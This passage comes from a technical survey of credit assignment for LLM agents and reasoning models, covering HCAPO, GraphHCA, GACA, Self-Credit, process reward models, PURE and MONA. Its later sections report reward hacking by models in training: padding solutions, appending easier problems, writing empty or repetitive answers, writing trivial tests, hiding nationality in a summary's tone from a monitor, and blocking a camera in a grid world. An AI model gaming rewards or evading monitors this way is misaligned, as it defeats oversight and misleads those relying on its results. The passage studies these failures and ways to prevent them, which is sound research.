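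HCAPO averages the log-probabilities of an action's tokens, converts the average back to a probability, and divides it by the mean of these probabilities over all actions in the attempt. It keeps the resulting ratio within fixed limits and multiplies it by the discounted return. HCAPO then standardises the product and adds it to GRPO's advantage, but drops the adjustment if it would lower the credit of an action in a successful attempt.

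The mean across actions is a questionable substitute for the action's original probability. Suppose an attempt has two actions. The first has probability 0.9 with or without conditioning on the outcome, so its true ratio is 1. Conditioning on the outcome raises the probability of the second from 0.2 to 0.6, so its true ratio is 3. HCAPO divides 0.9 and 0.6 by their mean, 0.75, and gets 1.2 and 0.8, so the routine action gets more credit than the decisive one. HCAPO also can't identify good turns in a failed attempt, because it multiplies each ratio by the return, which is 0.

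Tan and colleagues tested HCAPO on ALFWorld and on WebShop, where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with HCAPO succeeded in 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8% of WebShop tasks, well above GRPO. GiGPO did about as well, with 90.8% on ALFWorld. Its WebShop result was 72.8% according to Tan and colleagues but 75.2% according to *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, so it isn't clear which method was ahead there. Attempts at WebShop tasks took about 5.8 steps with HCAPO, compared with 7.8 with GRPO. On questions that required searching for information, HCAPO averaged 48.3% and GiGPO 47.2%.

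#### A ratio of success rates

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, show that the model doesn't have to estimate hindsight probabilities at all in some tasks. They assume that each action has a predictable result, that the only reward is for reaching a goal, and that the chance of success depends only on the current state. If Φ(s) is the agent's probability of eventually succeeding from state s, Bayes' rule reduces the hindsight ratio for an action that leads from s to s′ to

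Φ(s′) / Φ(s).

On the ten-step chain, with an agent that is right 90% of the time, each correct step multiplies Φ by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. This is the hindsight ratio found earlier, and GraphHCA uses its logarithm as the credit for the action.

To estimate Φ, GraphHCA merges identical states from all attempts in the group into one graph. It sets Φ to 1 at the goal and 0 at a failure. Every other state gets 0.95 times the average Φ of the states that followed it, weighted by how often each one followed. The factor of 0.95 makes long detours less valuable.

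In the kitchen example, two of the three attempts that opened the fridge succeeded, so Φ is 0.95 × 2/3, or 0.63, after that action. Φ is 0 after opening the oven, which GraphHCA raises to 0.01 because the logarithm of 0 is undefined. GraphHCA then standardises the credits over the four turns, which gives +0.58 to opening the fridge in all three attempts and −1.73 to opening the oven. In the attempt that opened the fridge but failed later, adding GRPO's −0.58 brings the action's total to zero, so the algorithm no longer discourages it. GiGPO with equal weights would give the same action −1.58.

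A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GraphHCA completed 96.9% of ALFWorld tasks, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 95.7%. For Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Zhu and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images. It solved 84.0% of puzzles with GraphHCA, compared with 71.1% with GRPO and 79.0% with GiGPO. GraphHCA's extra computation took 0.14 seconds per round of training, or 0.062% of the total time.

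Averaging over what followed each state seems to matter. When Zhu and colleagues instead gave each state the value of its best observed continuation, the smaller model's success rate on ALFWorld fell to 90.1%. Under this rule, a state from which one attempt in ten succeeds gets the same value as one from which every attempt succeeds, provided the shortest route to the goal is equally long.

GraphHCA's assumptions limit where it can work. States have to recur exactly, and merging them discards information about how the agent got there and how many turns it has left, even though opening the fridge is worth less with two turns left than with forty.

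### Mixing two kinds of credit

GiGPO gives its step-level comparison the same weight everywhere, although some comparisons are more reliable than others. GACA, the method proposed in *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, varies the weight from turn to turn. It measures how improbable the model found its own response, on average per token, and divides this by the average for the attempt to get a score c. The combined advantage is

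(1 − λ) × whole-attempt advantage + λ × step-level advantage,

where λ is 0.5 + 0.25c, up to a maximum of 1. A response of average surprise gets λ = 0.75, and one that is twice as surprising relies on the step-level comparison alone. The reasoning is that surprising responses tend to occur where the model might have done something else, so it matters more which action it chose. In a check of 32 pairs of turns, two fresh responses led to different actions 17.9% of the time at the turns with the higher scores and 10.4% at the others.

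With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GACA reached 96.9% on ALFWorld. The best fixed mixture reached 93.1%, the whole-attempt advantage alone 85.9%, and the step-level advantage alone 84.6%. Shuffling the scores among the turns of each attempt reduced GACA's result to 88.5%.

The evidence that the scores identify the right turns is weaker than these gaps suggest. The averages come from three evaluations of a trained model, not from three training runs. Shuffled weights average about 0.75, yet they did 3.9 points worse than a fixed weight of 0.75. Either randomly varying the weights hurts performance, or results differ between training runs by about as much as GACA gains. The 96.9% is also the score of the best checkpoint over 300 updates. GACA scored 92.2% after 150 updates, which is how long Zhu and colleagues trained.

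#### How far the results can be compared

The table gives success rates in percent for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an openly available model. Each GRPO figure was reported alongside the method it is compared with.

| Method | ALFWorld | GRPO on ALFWorld | WebShop | GRPO on WebShop | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 90.8 | 77.6 | 75.2 | 66.1 | no extra rollouts |
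| HCAPO | 91.4 | 77.6 | 73.8 | 66.1 | 8.3% of training time |
| GraphHCA | 96.9 | 73.4 | 82.4 | 75.4 | 0.06% of each round |
| GACA | 98.2 | 77.6 | 83.6 | 66.1 | about 0.02% of each round |

All four methods did much better than GRPO, but their order is uncertain. The HCAPO and GACA papers copied their GRPO results from the GiGPO paper rather than rerunning it. Wang and colleagues got 83.6% from GRPO with the same model on ALFWorld, ten points more than Zhu and colleagues report. GiGPO's original result was 90.8%, but it reached 93.8% in Zhu and colleagues' comparison and 95.6% in a newer version of the training software with a longer memory of past turns. This increase closes most of the gap between GiGPO and GraphHCA. Scores on ALFWorld are also close to the maximum, which leaves little room for the methods to differ.

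### Letting the agent cite its critical turns

In open-ended search, an agent rarely sees the same page of results twice, which makes it harder to match states. Self-Credit, a method by Yin and colleagues, starts from the agent's own judgment of which turns mattered. Whenever its working text reaches about 16,000 tokens, the agent writes a summary to replace the history and lists the few decisive turns. After answering, it also lists the decisive turns since the last summary.

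An agent could claim credit for everything by citing every turn, so Self-Credit checks the citations against the other attempts at the same question. It treats two searches as the same action if the documents they returned overlap by at least 60%. Each cited turn's advantage is then multiplied by a weight. For the earlier group of eight with two successes, the results are:

| Cited turn | Weight | Advantage |
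|---|---|---|
| In a success, also cited in the other success and in no failure | 2.5 | +4.33 |
| In a success, cited in no other attempt | 1.5 | +2.60 |
| In a success, also cited in a failure | 1 | +1.73 |
| In a failure, cited in at least two failures and no success | 1.5, falling to 1 during training | −0.87, rising to −0.58 |
| In a failure, otherwise | 1 | −0.58 |

Uncited turns keep their usual advantage. Because every weight is positive, Self-Credit never changes the sign of a turn's advantage. Training therefore still makes useful searches in failed attempts less likely and useless searches in successful attempts more likely.

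Yin and colleagues tested Self-Credit on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents in a fixed collection. They trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on 747 questions and tested them on 83 others, with three runs per method. With Self-Credit, the smaller model answered 40.6% correctly and the larger 47.0%, compared with 27.7% and 33.3% with GRPO. The best rival methods reached 32.1% and 41.4%, so Self-Credit led by about seven questions with the smaller model and five with the larger.

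Part of the gain over GRPO comes from the summaries, about a third with the smaller model and a quarter with the larger. An agent that wrote summaries but gave every turn equal credit reached 32.1% and 36.9%, respectively. Citations alone weren't enough. Without the comparison across attempts, the smaller model reached only 28.9%, less than the 32.5% it reached when randomly chosen citations went through the comparison. The penalty for turns that kept appearing in failures was especially important, because without it the smaller model searched excessively and didn't learn to commit to an answer.

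GiGPO was unreliable on these tasks. With the larger model, it beat GRPO on BrowseComp-Plus (38.2%), but not with the smaller one (26.1%). On GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and other tools, it reached 13.3%, compared with 34.3% for GRPO and 39.2% for Self-Credit. GiGPO may therefore hurt performance on tasks where states don't repeat, even though it works well in a simulated kitchen.

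Self-Credit makes its own simplifying assumption that turns contribute independently to the result. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this is only roughly true, since opening a document depends on the search that found it.

### How far this is from tasks that last days

The training tasks are short. In the GACA experiments, ALFWorld tasks allow at most 50 steps and WebShop tasks at most 15. Agents trained with Self-Credit took about 38 or 39 turns per question. An agent that took one turn every 30 seconds would take almost 2,000 turns in two eight-hour days, about 50 times as many as the Self-Credit agents took per question.

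Longer tasks also make it slower to collect a group of attempts. Yin and colleagues trained on BrowseComp-Plus for 115 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 16 questions per step. If each attempt took a day and each step waited for the previous one to finish, training would take almost four months, even with all 256 attempts in a step running at once. Overlapping the steps would save time, but the agent would learn from attempts made by an older version of itself.

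None of these experiments shows that credit from shared states or citations stays accurate over thousands of turns. In a longer task, attempts that start from the same point have more chances to diverge, so fewer of their later states are likely to match. An agent's summary of a week's work might also leave out the turn that mattered.

### What a log can't show

*From Reasoning to Agentic* covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026. Of these, 56 propose ways to assign credit and 13 deal with closely related problems. Of the 56 methods, 31 are for agents or for both agents and reasoning, 21 are for reasoning alone, and 4 are for groups of agents. The survey examines 42 of them in detail, including what each was compared with, whether the methods had equal budgets, and whether the authors reported uncertainty. It doesn't rank them because the experiments differ too much.

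Of those 42 methods, 32 explicitly address the difficulty of checking intermediate work, but only 10 address the possibility that the agent's history leaves out something relevant to the outcome. The survey proves that such an omission can make it impossible to tell whether an action helped or hurt.

For example, suppose a file is locked half the time. The agent can see whether it is locked, but the log records only the agent's commands and the result. The agent uses "force save" on locked files and "save" on unlocked ones, and it always succeeds. This could be because "save" fails on locked files and "force save" works on both kinds, in which case always using "force save" would succeed 50 percentage points more often than always using "save". Or it could be because "save" works on both kinds and "force save" corrupts unlocked files, in which case always using "force save" would succeed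 50 points less often. The log is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from it alone which command deserves more credit, however many attempts it contains.

The example depends on the agent's choice reflecting something the log omits. This is less of a problem for an agent that trains on its own complete transcripts. Its choices are random given the text it read, so over enough attempts, a hidden fact can't systematically favour one action over another. But GiGPO and GraphHCA discard part of the transcript when they match turns by what the agent currently sees. If the agents that open the fridge are mostly those that already found the apple, opening the fridge may get credit that belongs to finding the apple, even with more attempts.

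The survey also proves that restoring the same state, trying both actions and continuing in the same way gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between them. Fresh rollouts are based on this idea, but feeding the model the earlier text again isn't enough if the environment has changed. A simulated kitchen or a folder of code may be possible to restore exactly, but a sent email can't be undone.

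## Models that score each step

Comparing attempts works only when they share states or an experimenter can restore a state. A *process reward model* (PRM) avoids this requirement because it is a language model that reads a problem and a partial solution and scores the latest step directly. The main experiments are in mathematics, where a step is usually a line or a short paragraph of reasoning.

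Process reward models (PRMs) have two uses. In *best-of-N* selection, a fixed model writes N solutions to a problem, and the one with the highest PRM score becomes the answer. In training, the scores serve as rewards for updating the model that writes the solutions. A flaw in the PRM does limited damage in selection, because a solution that exploits it has to turn up by chance among the N, whereas in training, rewarding such a solution makes similar ones more likely.

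PRMs have worked best at selecting among solutions. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used a PRM to choose among 1,024 solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. A single solution was right 42.4% of the time, the most common answer 57.4%, and the PRM's choice 62.6%.

### Where the labels come from

#### People

Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and process supervision on grade-school maths in 2022. According to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the two methods led to similar final performance in that study, although process supervision reduced the number of right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and much more human feedback.

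To build the PRM800K training set, labellers read solutions written by a version of GPT-4 and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered ambiguous cases, such as a valid step that was a poor suggestion. The process reward model (PRM) learned only from the labels up to the first mistake. For a correct solution, these labels give no more information than the outcome, and for an incorrect one they add only the location of the first mistake. PRM800K has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

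The labellers mostly saw solutions that reached a wrong answer but had a high score from the current process reward model (PRM), because labelling solutions with obvious errors would have wasted their time. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these high-scoring solutions.

The process reward model (PRM) picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems when choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem. A model trained only on outcomes did slightly better than choosing the most common answer, and the PRM's lead over both grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and choosing the most common answer 61.3%.

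These two models were trained on different solutions, so the kind of label might not explain the whole gap. To test this, Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM in place of human labellers and trained smaller models on identical sets of solutions. Models trained on process labels still did better than those trained on outcome labels at every training set size. Outcome labels from the large PRM also produced better models than labels from checking the final answer, because a solution with faulty reasoning can still reach the right answer and pass the check. In the same setup, labelling convincing wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions chosen at random.

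Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning. Their results show that a process reward model can recognise good solutions, but not that it is safe to use as a reward in training.

#### Rollouts

Human labels are expensive, so Math-Shepherd (2023) replaces the labellers with rollouts. A language model finishes the solution several times from each step, and the step's label depends on how often the final answer is right. VinePPO uses the same idea, but Math-Shepherd uses the results to train a PRM, which can then score new steps without further rollouts.

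The method needs a known answer to every problem and a lot of computation. Its labels also measure how often the model reaches the right answer from a step, rather than whether the step is correct. A wrong step gets a good label if the model usually corrects the mistake later, and a correct step gets a bad one if the model can't finish the problem from there.

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) lists results on ProcessBench, a test with 3,400 solutions in which a model has to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on solutions with a mistake and its accuracy on solutions without one. Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 31.5 and a PRM trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. Both have 7 billion parameters, but Math-Shepherd's is based on an older language model, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

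#### Outcomes alone

PRIME, a method from 2025, gets step scores without labelling any steps. It compares a language model in training, π, with a fixed reference copy, π_ref. The score of a whole solution is

β log (π(solution) / π_ref(solution)),

where β is a constant. Training raises the score of solutions with a right answer and lowers the score of the others. The logarithm of a text's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so the total automatically splits into a score for each token or line.

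PRIME is a form of reward redistribution, and as with least-squares decomposition, many different ways of splitting the reward across steps fit the same outcomes. It also depends on known answers. Cheng and colleagues report that a model trained with PRIME averaged 48.9% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for the same base model trained on final answers with a recipe modelled on DeepSeek-R1's.

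#### Repeated judgements

ScalePRM needs neither human labellers nor known answers. A 32-billion-parameter language model checks each solution 16 times, and the method labels each step correct or incorrect by majority vote. It then keeps one written check that agrees with the majority on every step, and trains a smaller model to produce such checks. Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the automatic labels. The majority vote matched their labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

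A 14-billion-parameter PRM trained this way scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 66.4 when the checking model saw the correct answer but checked only once. Rahman and colleagues explain that knowing the answer biased the checking model, which tended to accept flawed steps if the final answer was right and reject sound ones if it was wrong.

The PRM still reached 65.1 with majority voting and 61.8 with single checks when the larger checking model was replaced by one with 14 billion parameters, the same size as the PRM. This suggests that the PRM's performance did not come only from learning to reproduce a better model's judgments.

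### Correctness, chance of success or progress

Human labels mostly measure whether a step is correct, while rollouts estimate the chance of success after it, which is the step's Q-value. A PRM can also measure progress, the change in the chance of success, which is the step's advantage. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving a problem and writes a line that restates the question. The line is correct and leaves the chance at 80%, so its Q-value is 0.8 and its advantage is 0.

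It is reasonable to look for a high chance of success when selecting among candidates, but adding Q-values together as rewards in training can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent can answer immediately and be certain of being right, or take three steps and be right 60% of the time. Answering immediately gives a total reward of 1. The longer route gives 0.6 at each step, or 1.8 in total, because the same chance of success is counted three times. An agent trained on these rewards would take the longer route.

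Jia and colleagues prove that such failures can be severe. They construct a task with returns between 0 and 1 in which the best policy for the Q-value rewards falls short of the truly best policy by at least 1/3. They also prove that the advantage doesn't have this problem, whichever policy it comes from. If μ is any fixed policy and π is the policy in training, then the advantages under μ that π collects in an attempt add up, on average, to

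(average return of π) − (average return of μ).

The second term doesn't depend on π, so maximising the total advantage is the same as maximising the return. In the example, both routes lose the same constant, so the immediate answer stays ahead by 0.4. On average, these rewards equal those of potential-based shaping with μ's value function as the potential.

The theorem does not establish how useful the rewards are. If μ always makes the wrong choice on the ten-step chain, its value is 0 in every state. The advantage of a right action is then 0 until the last step, where it is 1, so the agent receives the original delayed reward. If μ always makes the right choice, the agent receives the rewards of the ideal potential, which penalise every mistake immediately.

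Setlur and colleagues applied the idea in *Rewarding Progress* (2024). According to Jia and colleagues, the method estimates advantages from rollouts under a chosen policy, fits a PRM to those estimates, and trains the language model on the PRM's scores with a policy gradient.

Jia and colleagues bound how much return can be lost to errors in a fitted PRM. The bound grows with the horizon, the PRM's average error, and how much more often some policy could reach a step than that step appears in the PRM's training data. The last factor matters a great deal in practice because a model in training can start to write things that almost never occurred in the PRM's data, and the bound then guarantees very little.

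### Combining the scores

An algorithm that adds up correctness labels for each step can reward the wrong behaviour even if the labels are perfect. Emadi considers a chain of 100 steps, each independently correct with probability 0.99. The expected number of correct steps is 99, but the probability that the whole chain is correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

If every step has the same probability of being correct, raising that probability increases both the average number of correct steps and the chance that the whole attempt succeeds, so rewarding the sum of the step scores does no harm. These two quantities can conflict when a model has to trade accuracy on some steps for accuracy on others. Suppose one model always gets the first 99 of 100 steps right and the last one wrong, while another gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others. The first model averages one more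 correct step per attempt, but it never succeeds, while the second succeeds in about 13% of attempts.

Training directly on the probability that every step is correct avoids the conflict but brings back the problem of rare successes. In Emadi's model with independent steps, the gradient of this objective is smaller than the gradient of the sum by a factor of pᴴ⁻¹, where p is the success rate per step and H the number of steps. With p = 0.95 and H = 100, the factor is about 0.006. Emadi proposes a gradual change from one objective to the other,

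(1 − λ) × expected number of correct steps + λ × probability that all are correct,

with λ rising from 0 towards 1 as the model improves. If the two gradients don't point in conflicting directions, λ = 0.5 keeps at least half of the original gradient.

When researchers use step scores to choose among solutions, they usually avoid adding the scores. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the steps are correct, and others take the lowest score. The table compares these methods on three solutions: a sound one with five steps scored 0.95, a flawed one with nine steps scored 0.99 and one scored 0.10, and the same flawed solution with 90 more easy steps scored 0.99.

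| | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.75 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Flawed | 9.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Flawed and padded | 98.11 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The sum ranks both flawed solutions above the sound one, and the average ranks only the padded one above it. The product and the minimum rank both flawed solutions below the sound one. But the minimum doesn't account for doubt that accumulates across steps, so it gives Emadi's 100-step chain a score of 0.99.

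#### Training on the worst step

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, uses the minimum in training. The return at each step is the lowest score from there to the end, and any step after the worst one gets 0. To do this with existing software, PURE multiplies each score rᵢ by the weight

exp(−rᵢ/T) / (exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−rₙ/T))

and then adds the results as usual. With a small T, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. Cheng and colleagues set T to 0.1.

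The table shows the score each step would receive, before the algorithm subtracts a baseline, in a nine-step solution whose final answer is wrong. The first three steps plan the work, and the other six carry it out.

| Step | PRM score | Sum of scores from here on | PURE with T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.66 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.66 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.66 |
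| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.01 |

The sum strongly encourages the planning steps and discourages the rest, so a model trained this way learns to plan and never solve anything. PURE discourages every step up to the worst one, including five that the PRM scored highly. Cheng and colleagues argue that those steps led to the mistake, but discouraging them all gives up much of the detail that step scores were supposed to provide, so for a failed solution PURE isn't very different from a penalty for the wrong answer.

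PURE made training much more stable. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average on five maths benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With PURE, the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reached 49.3% without using any known answers, compared with 48.3% for training on final answers alone. The runs with PRM scores needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems.

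The best result, 53.3%, came from combining PURE's PRM scores with known answers for a tenth of the problems. Most of the lead over using PRM scores alone or answers alone comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the combination solved 33 of 40 problems and the other two methods solved 24 each. On the other four benchmarks, the combination averaged 46.0%, PRM scores alone 45.4% and answers alone 45.3%. The evidence for combining them is stronger with two other base models, where the combination beat training on answers by 3.8 and 2.7 points, with gains on several benchmarks.

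### How models exploit step scores

#### Appending an easier problem

Rahman and colleagues first rewarded a model whenever their process reward model (PRM) judged the whole solution correct. The model learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. On a problem about how many minutes a walk would take, the model gave a wrong answer, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and received the full reward.

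The training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. A scorer that judged only the final result worked until about step 400, then failed suddenly. A format rule stopped the exploit by giving a solution no reward unless it contained exactly one answer and nothing after it.

#### Padding a solution with easy steps

In another version, the share of correct steps made up 40% of the reward and the verdict on the whole solution made up the other 60%. If three of four steps are correct but the solution is wrong, the reward is 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. If the model then splits the same correct work into nine steps and leaves the mistake as it is, nine of ten steps are correct and the reward rises to 0.4 × 9/10 = 0.36.

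During training, the model's solution to the same problem grew from 19 steps after 80 training steps to 39 after 270, with separate lines for trivial additions and for restating the question. This way of using the process reward model (PRM) was the least accurate of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

A more careful scheme, *selective advantage*, also failed because of padding. It gives each step the GRPO advantage of the whole solution, but sets it to zero for steps the PRM marks correct in below-average solutions and steps it marks incorrect in above-average ones. As the solutions got longer, the PRM judged them less reliably and marked only a few steps as wrong, so the scheme changed almost nothing in successful solutions.

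#### Putting everything into one step

A different reward led the model to write fewer steps instead of padding its solutions. Each correct step in a solution of K steps earned 1/K, so adding steps no longer raised the total. But the algorithm also subtracted the average step reward from every step. If that average is 0.2, a correct four-step solution totals 1 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.2, while a correct one-step solution totals 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The model learned to put its whole solution into a single step, so the process reward model (PRM) had no separate steps to score.

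Cheng and colleagues had the same problem in PURE when they subtracted a per-step average. They solved it by using a per-token baseline, divided by the maximum solution length, so that the number of steps no longer mattered. Rahman and colleagues attribute both padding and single-step solutions to the lack of a penalty on step counts, but they don't specify the penalty.

These exploits are possible because the model being trained sets the boundaries between steps. Any reward that depends on the number of steps therefore creates an incentive to move them.

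#### Writing nothing, or the same thing repeatedly

Taking the minimum step score, as PURE does, delays reward hacking but doesn't prevent it. Every run that relied on PRM scores alone eventually failed, and in one of them the hacking began at training step 270. The model started to write only "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. The PRM scores each step using only what came before it, so the score doesn't account for the missing solution, and these phrases contain no mathematical error. When a response is a single harmless step, the minimum is just that step's score, so taking it doesn't lower the reward.

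Including known answers for a tenth of the problems stopped this, because an empty solution never matches the known answer. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a PRM that writes out its reasoning might also catch such cases. Rahman and colleagues' PRM writes out its reasoning, but models still got undeserved high scores from it by appending easier problems.

Checking solutions against known answers didn't prevent every failure. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM scores, a model trained with both kinds of reward began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. These solutions passed both the answer check and the PRM, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues then withheld the outcome reward from solutions that a repetition detector flagged, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

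### DeepSeek's objection and later replies

DeepSeek trained R1 without PRMs and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts in its 2025 paper on the model. Cheng and colleagues cite that paper for the concern that a model can hack rewards produced by a neural network. In their own experiments, training with only a PRM failed in every run, which supports the concern. But PURE shows that a PRM can provide most of the training signal if some known answers are also used to limit hacking, and that stopping training early can preserve a good model.

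Rahman and colleagues make the stronger claim that their PRM can replace known answers altogether. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 17,000 problems and tested it on six maths benchmarks. The model averaged 47.4% when trained with rewards from the PRM and 43.9% when rewarded for matching the known answer, and the PRM-trained version scored higher on all six benchmarks. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, it led by only one question out of 30 each time, but the lead was larger when the researchers averaged 16 attempts per question (26.7% against 22.7% in 2024, and 22.7% against 15.8% in 2025).

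Some models improve even with meaningless rewards, so Rahman and colleagues also trained one with rewards set by coin flips, and its accuracy didn't change. They then tried rewarding answers that matched the most common of the model's own 16 answers. This initially worked about as well as rewarding matches with known answers, but training collapsed after 150 steps because the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time. The process reward model doesn't change during training, so the model can't raise its reward simply by agreeing with itself.

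The PRM behind the 47.4% result wrote an explanation and a judgement for every step, but the algorithm used only its final verdict and gave every token in the solution the same advantage. This is in effect outcome supervision, so the result isn't evidence for rewarding single steps. One possible reason the PRM did better than checking against known answers is that it read the reasoning and could reject a lucky guess.

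Comparisons on three of the benchmarks, MATH-500 and the two AIME sets, help to separate the effects:

| Reward during training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Coin flips | 29.7 |
| Verdict of a model that judges only the whole solution | 33.5 |
| Verdict of a PRM that labels steps without explanation | 34.0 |
| Match with the known answer | 38.0 |
| Verdict of a PRM that explains each label | 41.1 |
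| The same PRM, with selective advantage | 44.0 |

Labelling each step before the verdict added only half a point, while explaining the labels added seven. Using the step labels in the reward, through selective advantage, added about three more. This last gain is the experiment's most direct evidence for step-level rewards, but selective advantage is vulnerable to padding.

Rahman and colleagues tested ScalePRM only on maths, where checking answers can show whether training has gone wrong. Their method would be most useful for problems with no known answer, but a collapse like the one caused by appended problems would be much harder to notice there.

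## Rewarding an action before its outcome is known

Redistributing a return, comparing attempts and running rollouts all require outcomes, but some outcomes arrive too late to train on. If a streaming service changes its recommendations this week, it won't know until next year whether more subscribers stayed, and by then it will probably have changed the recommendations many times. In such cases, the reward has to come from a forecast of the outcome.

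A forecast can also replace an outcome that arrives in time but is easy to game. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method for this case.

### Approval from an overseer who looks ahead

MONA stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. In state s, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + the average of (γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

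where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at the steps that follow. MONA looks for the action that maximises

r(s, a) + approval(s, a).

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The objective excludes later rewards. The algorithm cuts each attempt into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and updates the policy as if every step were a complete attempt.

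Rewarding an action before its outcome is known removes the delay. On the ten-step chain, an overseer who approves of right actions and disapproves of wrong ones gives the agent full feedback at every step, but the overseer has to be able to tell them apart.

Potential-based shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged because they cancel when added up over an attempt. Approval in MONA resembles a shaping reward, but MONA never adds up rewards across steps, so the overseer's beliefs help determine which policy is best.

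#### Why train on approval at all

Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces any sequence of actions that ends in a high return, whether or not anyone understands why it worked. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the grandmaster Lee Sedol, it played a 37th move in the second game that top players at first took for a blunder. Because the rules of Go define winning exactly, a plan that wins is good even if it looks strange. When the reward is only a proxy for the real goal, a strange plan with a high return may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the proxy, and an overseer who doesn't understand the plan can't tell which.

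Farquhar and colleagues study *multi-step reward hacking*, where the undesired result requires at least two steps. An early step can look harmless and still make the evaluation of later steps unreliable. Scoring each step doesn't solve this if the algorithm still adds up the rewards, because the agent then learns a process that looks good at every step and also gets a high final reward.

Penalising bad behaviour can make it harder to detect. In a hypothetical example from the MONA paper, an agent that is supposed to earn money starts sending ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If the scanner's alarms become part of the reward, ordinary training may teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra approval, because the overseer sees no reason why it would help. This works even if the overseer has never thought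 about compression.

MONA removes only the incentive to prepare for rewards at later steps, so the agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer.

#### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in one grid world and on two tasks for a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, in which each step is a whole response.

In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a small Python problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The model also received a reward for the share of the tests its code passed, with ten times the weight of the score for the tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, for instance by giving them all the same expected output. Its measured reward was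 high, but its code did badly on tests it hadn't seen. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. Both methods used the same scores, but under MONA the reward for the code didn't influence how the model wrote the tests.

Gemini was already good at the programming problems, so the experimenters told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. This left room for training to improve its performance, but Farquhar and colleagues think the instruction affected learning in subtle ways.

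In the loan task, the model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any hint of the applicant's nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues generated the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A decision earned +1 or −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

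MONA scored about 0.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored well above that, although its penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. Its summary for a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 praised a low debt-to-income ratio, while its summary for an English teacher with the same figures warned about how little money was left. When the experimenters changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while MONA's hardly changed.

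The grid world, Camera Dropbox, allows up to 50 steps. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to push in only one. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, for nearly twice the reward. A MONA agent, which optimised one step at a time with good approval, pushed in one box, while agents that optimised many steps ahead learned to block the camera. MONA training also removed the blocking behaviour from a policy that always used it, so MONA's success doesn't depend on the agent never discovering that behaviour.

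The approval in Camera Dropbox was unrealistically good, because Farquhar and colleagues computed it from a policy that already solved the task as intended. When they added noise to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well. At moderate noise levels, some horizons were still long enough for the agent to perform well but too short for it to block the camera.

#### What MONA gives up

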